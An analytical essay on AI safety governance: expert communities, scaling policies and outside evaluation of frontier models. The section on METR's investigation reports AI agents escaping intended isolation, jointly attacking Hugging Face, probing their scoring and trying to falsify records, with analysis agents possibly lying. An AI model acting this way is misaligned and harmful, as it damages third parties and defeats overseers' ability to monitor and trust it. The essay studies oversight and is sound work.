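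The study has limits. A funder's list of grants leads first to people the funder already trusted, which may make the community look more uniform than it is. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine rival communities in depth, so they can't show that these habits are unique to AI safety. On the podcast Ahmed said that the field's think tanks, charities and polls work much as such institutions always have. She is also an open critic and told Overthink that institutions "fell for this hype". Her team's definition of an epistemic community is looser than Haas's, since it requires only shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The study also doesn't settle whether the community's beliefs are true, because people can reach correct or incorrect conclusions through either forums or journals.

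### The line between safety and ethics

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for the ways scientists set their work apart from a rival's. In one of his examples, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science was useful and rested on facts when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Public authority and money depended on where he drew the boundary.

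People who study harm from AI draw a boundary of this kind between safety and ethics. Researchers in AI ethics work mainly on bias, discrimination and accountability in systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller set out an argument from each camp. Ethics researchers argue that worry about unlikely future disasters takes money and talent away from people whom AI already harms. Safety researchers argue that engineers can't easily turn a call for justice or inclusion into a change to a model. In making these arguments, both camps also claim authority with policymakers, ethics researchers by offering evidence of actual harm and safety researchers by offering technical precision.

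In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a simpler and broader definition, which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on biased hiring software. They find that safety researchers often talk as if the field were narrower. A government that uses the narrow definition to set up an AI safety body will recruit from one camp and may never notice that it has left out the other.

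Roytburg and Miller measured how far apart the safety and ethics camps are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then filtered them with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and again with a language model, which left 6,442 relevant papers. They linked coauthors in a network of 4,564 people, excluding anyone with only one paper.

Of the links between authors, 83.1 per cent were within one camp. Only about half would have been if authors had chosen collaborators without regard to camp. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the total because a link between camps counts once in the total but also once against each camp separately. Five per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between camps. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected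 authors, the share of links within a camp rose to 90.7 per cent.

The division is real, but these numbers may exaggerate it. About half of the 4,564 authors had records with keywords from both lists. The published percentages exactly match a count with only two categories, so the study apparently either left these authors out or put them in one camp. It also excludes preprints and forum posts, where much safety work first appears.

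### Who supplied evidence to policymakers

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by background and analysed how they described AI's past, present and future. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach argues that their descriptions made some forms of regulation seem impractical or even anti-American.

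With only 21 witnesses, industry's share depends a good deal on who counts as industry. At one hearing in July 2023, Amodei testified beside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two university computer scientists who share many of the safety community's concerns. The last hearing was for "insiders", and its witnesses included former employees who had become critics of the developers. Former employees may have inside knowledge of the industry without any obligation to it.

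Senators chose those witnesses, but anyone may comment on a rule proposed by a federal agency, and the balance there looks different. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies, each of which had led to some government response. It used a language model to extract the sources cited in each comment. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence overall. Universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. Preprints made up nearly half of the cited research, and a small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of all self-citations.

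Tran and colleagues looked for information capture, in which companies gain control of a decision by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match. They found little sign that public comments alone have this effect, but companies can also meet officials in private. A count of citations also doesn't show which ones a regulator believed. The researchers excluded 10,452 short comments, about four-fifths of them from individuals. Their civil society category combines safety organisations with consumer and civil rights groups, so the study doesn't show how much of the evidence came from the safety community.

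### Four tests of independence

Readers can judge an organisation's independence better by asking who could change or suppress its researchers' findings than by looking at its label.

- **Who pays?** A funder or employer can end a grant or a salary. Safety non-profits rely heavily on a small circle of donors, including Coefficient Giving, which also funds Transformer.
- **Who grants access?** Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, and the developer may refuse next time.
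- **Who chooses the question?** A study can be rigorous and still avoid the subject that would embarrass its sponsor.
- **Who can block publication?** If an interested party can suppress bad results, the good results that do appear are worth less.

The typical answers differ with where a researcher works.

| | Employee of a developer | Non-profit evaluator | University researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
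| Who pays | The developer | Mostly donors | The university and grant-makers, sometimes including companies |
| Who grants access | The developer | The developer, for unreleased models | The developer, unless the model is public |
| Who chooses the question | The developer, with varying freedom for staff | The organisation, within what donors support | The researcher, within what grants support |
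| Who can block publication | The developer | Depends on the terms of access | Usually nobody, unless a contract says otherwise |

Influence over which questions researchers study is the hardest kind to see from outside. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, the safety researcher who advises xAI, complained about the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. He called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. If he is right, a developer and grant-makers have influenced what people study without altering any results.

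The power to block publication can also discourage research even if no one uses it. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Transformer, described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and posts for unflattering implications. He said researchers who expected a refusal wondered why they should start the project. This is one person's account of one company, but the same effect is plausible wherever an employer reviews research before release. This effect makes a veto more serious than most funding ties, because a donor who first sees the results on publication day can only withhold the next grant.

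### Independence, impartiality and competence

A researcher who passes all four tests is free of control by interested parties but may still be biased. Impartiality means weighing evidence the same way whichever side it favours. A campaigner who takes no industry money but dismisses every reassuring result is independent but not impartial. A developer's employee may be impartial, although outsiders would find that hard to confirm.

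Haas's definition of an expert community includes shared values, so he never expected its members to be neutral about goals. Tran and colleagues draw a related distinction between issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the choice towards one policy, and honest brokers, who use it to show policymakers a wider range of options. An expert's funding doesn't determine their role, so a company scientist could be an honest broker and an unpaid volunteer could be an issue advocate.

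A law professor with no ties to industry may lack the competence to judge whether a biological weapons evaluation was hard enough. Many of the people who can judge this learned how at a developer, and they need continued access to its models to keep their knowledge current. A government that accepts only advisers with no such ties will lose some of the best-informed ones. It can reduce this loss by training its own testers, or by giving outside researchers a legal right of access so that they don't depend on the developer's goodwill.

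## Scaling policies: how they work and who wrote them

The scaling policy is the clearest joint product of developers and safety researchers. In it, the developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold, the level of that ability at which ordinary precautions are no longer enough. The developer then tests its new models to see how close they are to the threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer must strengthen its safeguards or, under the original design, halt.

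In a scaling policy, a company promises to act when a model reaches a set threshold. It makes this promise before it has a finished product that the promise would delay. People who disagree about how soon models will reach the threshold can also accept the same text, because someone who thinks it is decades away gives up little by agreeing.

### A biological-weapons threshold in practice

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers known weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A model that only repeats textbook facts about anthrax doesn't reach the threshold, because that help isn't significant. A model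 that is useful only to an experienced virologist doesn't reach it either.

Testers can start with quick checks, such as written questions about laboratory methods. If a model can't answer them, the developer can argue that it is unlikely to be much help to anyone. A good score is harder to interpret, because knowing how a procedure works is different from carrying it out. By February 2026, when Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, its models passed most of the quick tests. The company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, or that it was high. It had also supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous too, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

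Because of this doubt, Anthropic has acted as if its models had reached the threshold. Since May 2025 it has applied the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, to the relevant models. They include classifiers, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers and block dangerous content. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards. It guards the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could use them to run the model without classifiers. Anthropic didn't have to halt anything at this threshold because it could put the safeguards in place at what it considers a reasonable cost.

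The higher threshold covers new weapons. A model reaches it when a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need, and so develop a weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic plans to respond by extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which every developer could argue strongly that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably jailbreak or steal its model. That would probably require the second-highest of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally.

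### From ARC Evals to the rest of the industry

On 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic published the policy that ARC Evals had inspired, ARC Evals (now METR) proposed a general version for all frontier developers. The group asked developers to state which signs of danger would show that further scaling was unsafe, what protections they relied on until then, and how they would catch the warning signs early. It also asked them to be ready to pause if their protections fell behind, and to be accountable, which included making sure that nobody changed the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

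The order of these events fits the interpretation that developers and researchers worked as partners, because one developer had already shown what it would accept by the time ARC Evals addressed the industry. Early drafts would show how equal the partnership was by showing what the researchers asked for and did not get.

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It scored models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. In April 2025 the company rewrote the framework around two levels, High and Critical, and removed persuasion from it. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system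 without comparable safeguards.

Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. The company planned two kinds of response, tighter security against theft of the model and restrictions on its use, but left much of the choice between them until a model came close to one of the levels. It revised the framework twice in 2025, and the second revision added a level for harmful manipulation.

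Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging both rivals to publish theirs. That is plausible, but the British government was also pressing companies to publish safety policies before the Bletchley summit, so the rivals may have been responding to Anthropic, the government or both. METR recorded in August 2024 that these three frameworks were the only detailed ones that predated the Seoul commitments.

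The twelve developers that METR counted in December 2025 were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but have no framework, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. METR warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing it.

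### One text, several readers

In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described how a natural history museum at Berkeley got trappers, amateur collectors and zoologists to work together. Trappers wanted to be paid, collectors wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and zoologists wanted evidence about evolution. But all of them could handle the same specimens and fill in the same forms. Star and Griesemer called these boundary objects, meaning things that keep one identity across groups while each group uses them for its own purposes.

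A scaling policy works in much the same way. Managers at Anthropic hoped it would make staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and the company credits it with better classifiers. ARC Evals saw it as a way to establish in advance when scaling should stop. It said openly in 2023 that it hoped to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. For officials, it was a document they could ask every company to publish. None of these groups had to persuade the others to share its purpose.

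The arrangement becomes harder to maintain when someone has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. This happened in 2026 with automated AI research, which matters because AI systems that speed up their own development could bring on every other danger sooner. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause.

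Anthropic counts progress by multiplication, so "double" here means making two normal years' gains in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in all. To double that progress, the company would have to make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily have this effect.

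On 8 July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the definition so that the threshold would not count as met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making that progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Its next risk report, published in August, covered models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading a second METR study that month. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

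Within days Anthropic gave two answers of its own. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic wrote on 9 November, in its document on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended prospectus, it told prospective shareholders that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research.

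Outsiders can't easily check any of these readings. METR had extensive access to internal data for the second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. The wording that let different groups accept the policy therefore also left the company much room for interpretation as it neared the threshold. Anthropic did eventually declare the threshold met, which a company determined to avoid the label would have been unlikely to do.

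### What the policies commit companies to

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, have tried to measure how much readers can hold developers to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each of the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations and reasons so that others can check it.

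Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. The science being too young is a poor excuse for scoring below that, because at least one company has already made each of the commitments required.

The weakest areas bear directly on the threshold mechanism. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most scored almost nothing for looking for dangers beyond those already listed. Companies tended to write that they "may consider" costly steps such as pausing. Governance had the widest gap between best and usual practice, 75 per cent against 20, although companies could copy much of it from other industries without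 new science. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero.

These scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document says. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring takes judgement. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, and a critic could ask whether nuclear power is the right comparison for a field with no settled methods. Even someone who doubts the percentages can use the study's main complaint, that readers of these frameworks often can't predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

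Even if every company followed its policy perfectly, the lack of coordination that Mengesha describes would matter after a failure. Suppose a model copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself. A cloud provider, a rival developer and a government agency might all have to act, and none would know the others' plans. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players together had to contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know where the dangerous threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate.

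Mengesha proposes a public register of scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would make them act and what resources they would commit. Some might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to follow their plan. The proposal is untested, and Mengesha recognises that companies have reasons to keep their plans vague. But the experiments help to explain a problem that Anthropic reported in the same year. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it was unsure whether its models had reached the thresholds, which weakened its case to others.

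### Version 3 and the pledge to pause

The 2023 policy went through several revisions before Anthropic rewrote it completely.

| Version | Date | Some of the main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy, with safety levels and a commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces preset tests with a general case that a model is far enough from a threshold; lengthens the interval between full assessments from three months to six |
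| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Redefine the automated research threshold twice and the threshold for new weapons once; give the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews |

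Before February 2026, Anthropic's central promise was the public commitment that opened its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause if the company couldn't put the right measures in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. Under the current text, Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold, in two cases. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it delays until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every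 competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, which Anthropic must then match. Neither case covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when a pause would hurt the company most. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

Its main reason is that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. If Anthropic stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledges that this had not yet happened. It also blames the uncertainty of its tests and a political climate hostile to regulation. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for any company alone. RAND describes its top security level as "currently not possible" and thinks that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.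 Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but thought that this would go against the policy's purpose.

In exchange it offered more disclosure, and it now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that it grades in public. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports on one goal, set in February 2026, to find jailbreaks in the company's biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic built an automated system, compared the results with those of bounties run between April and September, and marked the goal complete in October, almost three months early. Unlike most frameworks, the roadmap set a goal specific enough to miss, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

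The press and many safety researchers focused on what Anthropic had removed from its policy. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had told Business Insider it would "no longer abide by" its commitment to pause, citing heightened competition and the lack of effective regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many close observers believed the company had broken its word. Some had concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything, and they saw little reason for other companies to make such a promise if the one best known for it couldn't keep it.

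Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic could not back out of its commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic's employees had talked of revising the policy as they learned more, but had not said that it depended on what other companies did, and that the text itself had read as unconditional.

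Karnofsky is right about the escape clause, which Mengesha also noted and called a relaxation of the company's commitments. But the commenter is right that changing a promise because of new knowledge differs from making it depend on what rivals do. The opening summary of version 2.2 gave little hint of such a condition, so outsiders who relied on the summary had good reason to feel misled.

ARC Evals' 2023 proposal had treated readiness to pause as a basic part of a good policy, but Anthropic removed its firm pledge to pause before the pledge had ever led to one. That counts against describing the researchers as partners, though Anthropic kept the thresholds and widened METR's access to its data. Some of the sharpest criticism came from within the safety community, which counts against describing the researchers as captured. Nathan Calvin, who campaigned for SB 53 at Encode, included the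 abandoned commitment in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei answered with decisions that had required some sacrifice from Anthropic, including its support for SB 53, its strict filtering of biological content and its delay of a model called Mythos.

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed its AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves and described voluntary steps that Amodei hopes to formalise. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. The company also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said that no safety incident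 had caused the delay.

These steps are evidence against the critics who expected little interference with business. However, Anthropic presented the delay as its own initiative, not as a requirement of its policy. The policy ties its firmest duties to a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not. Whether its statement about the company's overall progress triggers those duties is debatable. Outsiders learned of the delay from a blog post, although a scaling policy was supposed to let them know beforehand when a developer would stop.

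### When the author can rewrite the model for a law

Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nobody outside the company has a vote, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. But it keeps a public log of changes and the reasons for them, which Stelling and colleagues consider necessary for telling honest learning from a quiet weakening of standards.

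Some of the changes in the log came shortly before Anthropic had to apply the requirement concerned. It stopped requiring the ASL-3 security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders in the same month that it first applied ASL-3, and it narrowed the automated research threshold a week before the date on which its August report was based. It gave reasons for both changes, arguing in the insider case that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many users sharing a jailbreak than from an employee stealing the model. The timing doesn't prove bad faith, because a company learns most about a requirement when it has to meet it, although that is also when it has the strongest interest in making the requirement easier.

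How much a change to a company's scaling policy matters to the public depends on how legislators use the policy. If they copy a threshold into a statute, it still applies after the company changes its policy. If they instead require each company to follow its own policy, a company can reduce its legal duty by editing the document. California mostly took the second approach in SB 53 and left out the pledge to pause, so the state could not enforce that pledge when Anthropic dropped it.

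Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them an incentive to promise less, or to promise it vaguely. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine under SB 53 at $1 million per violation and note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic now addresses legal requirements in documents separate from its scaling policy. Calvin complains that one of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, is weaker than the scaling policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If he is right, regulators cannot enforce Anthropic's more demanding commitments, which are in the scaling policy.

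Anthropic argues in its current policy that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided both which of them must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

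## Evaluations: who tests the models and on whose terms

Third parties can't judge a developer's case for safety unless someone outside the company can test its models well enough to disagree with it. Only a handful of organisations do this work, and all need the developer's permission to test a model before its public release.

### Testing while a decision waits

Sheila Jasanoff studied this kind of knowledge well before *States of Knowledge*, in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book about the scientists who advise American agencies on matters such as pesticides and food safety. She called their work regulatory science and contrasted it with ordinary research. A university biologist can run another experiment when a result is ambiguous and answers mainly to other biologists, whereas an adviser to a regulator works to a deadline, often with unpublished studies that the manufacturer paid for,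 and also answers to courts, legislators and the press. The evidence seldom settles the question in time, so the parties also argue about how much evidence is enough.

One of her cases concerns Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to ban it as a likely cause of cancer. The agency's scientific advisers thought the animal studies were too weak, so the agency asked the manufacturer for new ones, and growers kept spraying in the meantime. The advisers' standard of proof therefore also determined whether people would eat sprayed apples for the next few years.

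Anthropic treated its biological-weapons threshold as crossed because its capability tests on frontier models couldn't settle whether it had been, and the company still had models to release. There is no agreed rule for how many hours of failed attempts by experts would justify concluding that the threshold has not been crossed.

A government agency decided whether growers could use Alar, but an AI developer usually decides for itself whether to release a model, and it also runs most of the tests. Much of the argument over proof therefore happens inside one company, and outsiders join it on terms the company has agreed to.

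### One test from start to finish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one assessment in unusual detail. Staff from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026. They will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). OpenAI has therefore written most of the tasks, but Transluce may also run some of its own tests on the available models.

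OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and may read each model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The team will also see transcripts from earlier training and test runs. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

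Transluce has editorial control of the report, but OpenAI reads it first and may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, a heavy restriction because outsiders have no other way to learn about them. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings and hears disputes over access and redaction.

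After that, the terms Transluce lists don't require OpenAI to fix a model, delay one or reply to a criticism. If a model fails a test, a board committee and perhaps the public will learn of it, and one of them would have to press the company to act. Pesticide regulation is stricter, because an agency can ban a product that fails a test.

### Two government institutes and a non-profit

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute within its science and technology department around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US Commerce Department started a similar institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within its standards agency. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), records that the British institute listed designing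 and running evaluations of advanced AI as one of its three core functions, and that the American one said it aimed to champion "empirically grounded tests".

Neither institute could compel a developer to take part. The British institute relied on promises the companies had made at Bletchley. It said early on that it was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would publish only part of its results. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published reports on both.

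METR is older than either institute. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model in March 2023, but it had no access to the final version and could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. It takes no payment from developers for its assessments, though it accepts free use of their models.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
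| Who pays | British taxpayers | US taxpayers | Donors, with free model use from developers |
| Who grants access | The developer, unless the model is openly available | The developer, with the same exception | The developer, with the same exception |
| Who chooses the question | The institute, within the government's priorities | The institute, within the administration's priorities | METR, within what the developer agrees to |
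| Who can block publication | The institute chooses what to publish and protects companies' confidential information | Much the same | Depends on the agreement; developers can usually redact |

The government institutes are the most financially independent of developers, because no developer can cut their budgets. But the governments that fund them have interests too. The British government announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services on the same day it renamed its institute. All three are in the same weak position on access to models. CAISI could test China's DeepSeek models in 2025 without asking anyone, because DeepSeek had put them online for download, but the leading American developers don't release their best models that way.

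### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders study what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, was on contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation as well as its findings.

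The agreement covered seven questions and a window of 18 days. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases, and OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark's design had contributed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thought a full inquiry should trace the behaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. The agreement excluded both subjects, along with the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

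The team first spent two days on OpenAI's premises. After they pointed out gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. By the third visit they had around 1,300, most of them from a simpler search that was less likely to miss relevant agents. To check how complete the new set was, they took 100 random messages that agents had sent and looked for the transcript behind each. They concluded that they had slightly over 90 per cent of the relevant activity.

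From that evidence they established that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Nearly all were copies of two models. The agents seemed to be trying to find out how the benchmark would score them, and some looked for ways to falsify their own records. The evidence also helped answer OpenAI's extra question. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be attacked in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task had more reason to cheat.

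Wijk and colleagues could not say how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had to take OpenAI's word for some facts, including that the transcripts were unredacted, although they saw no sign of redaction.

Wijk and colleagues also relied on OpenAI for their main analysis tool. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis, using roughly $400,000 worth of free credits. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught them making errors and being too charitable to the agents under study, and could not rule out that the model had lied. METR took no fee, but an investigator with its own computing power and a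 choice of models would have been in a stronger position.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, except a general description of the scope and terms. It removed some context about how the main model was trained and limited the investigation team to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though the team's private report had more than a hundred. The team could say publicly whether anything important was missing, and they said nothing was, apart from the gaps marked in the text. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and asked for the access and editorial freedom that American air-crash investigators have.

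### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders used to test a model mainly shortly before its release. Such a test would have missed the July attack, because the main model involved was one that OpenAI said it never intended to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that evaluators need to be inside the company while it trains and uses its models. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is one of the organisations that would do the work, but the argument holds for any model that a developer keeps for internal use.

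People who had shaped frontier policy from the start supported third-party assessment of developers' safety and security practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) argued for it in January 2026. Its co-authors included Markus Anderljung and Cullen O'Keefe, who had helped draft the 2023 paper on frontier regulation.

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Both companies then signed the White House accord, which calls for independent auditors or evaluators but is not legally binding.

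Anthropic moved first, giving six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams in October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators start on more restrictive terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. A middle tier will allow evaluators to publish without approval but give them less access than METR has.

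On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Transluce, METR, Apollo and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That makes Goodfire more of a contractor than a check on OpenAI.

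Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the people controlling them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the other conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

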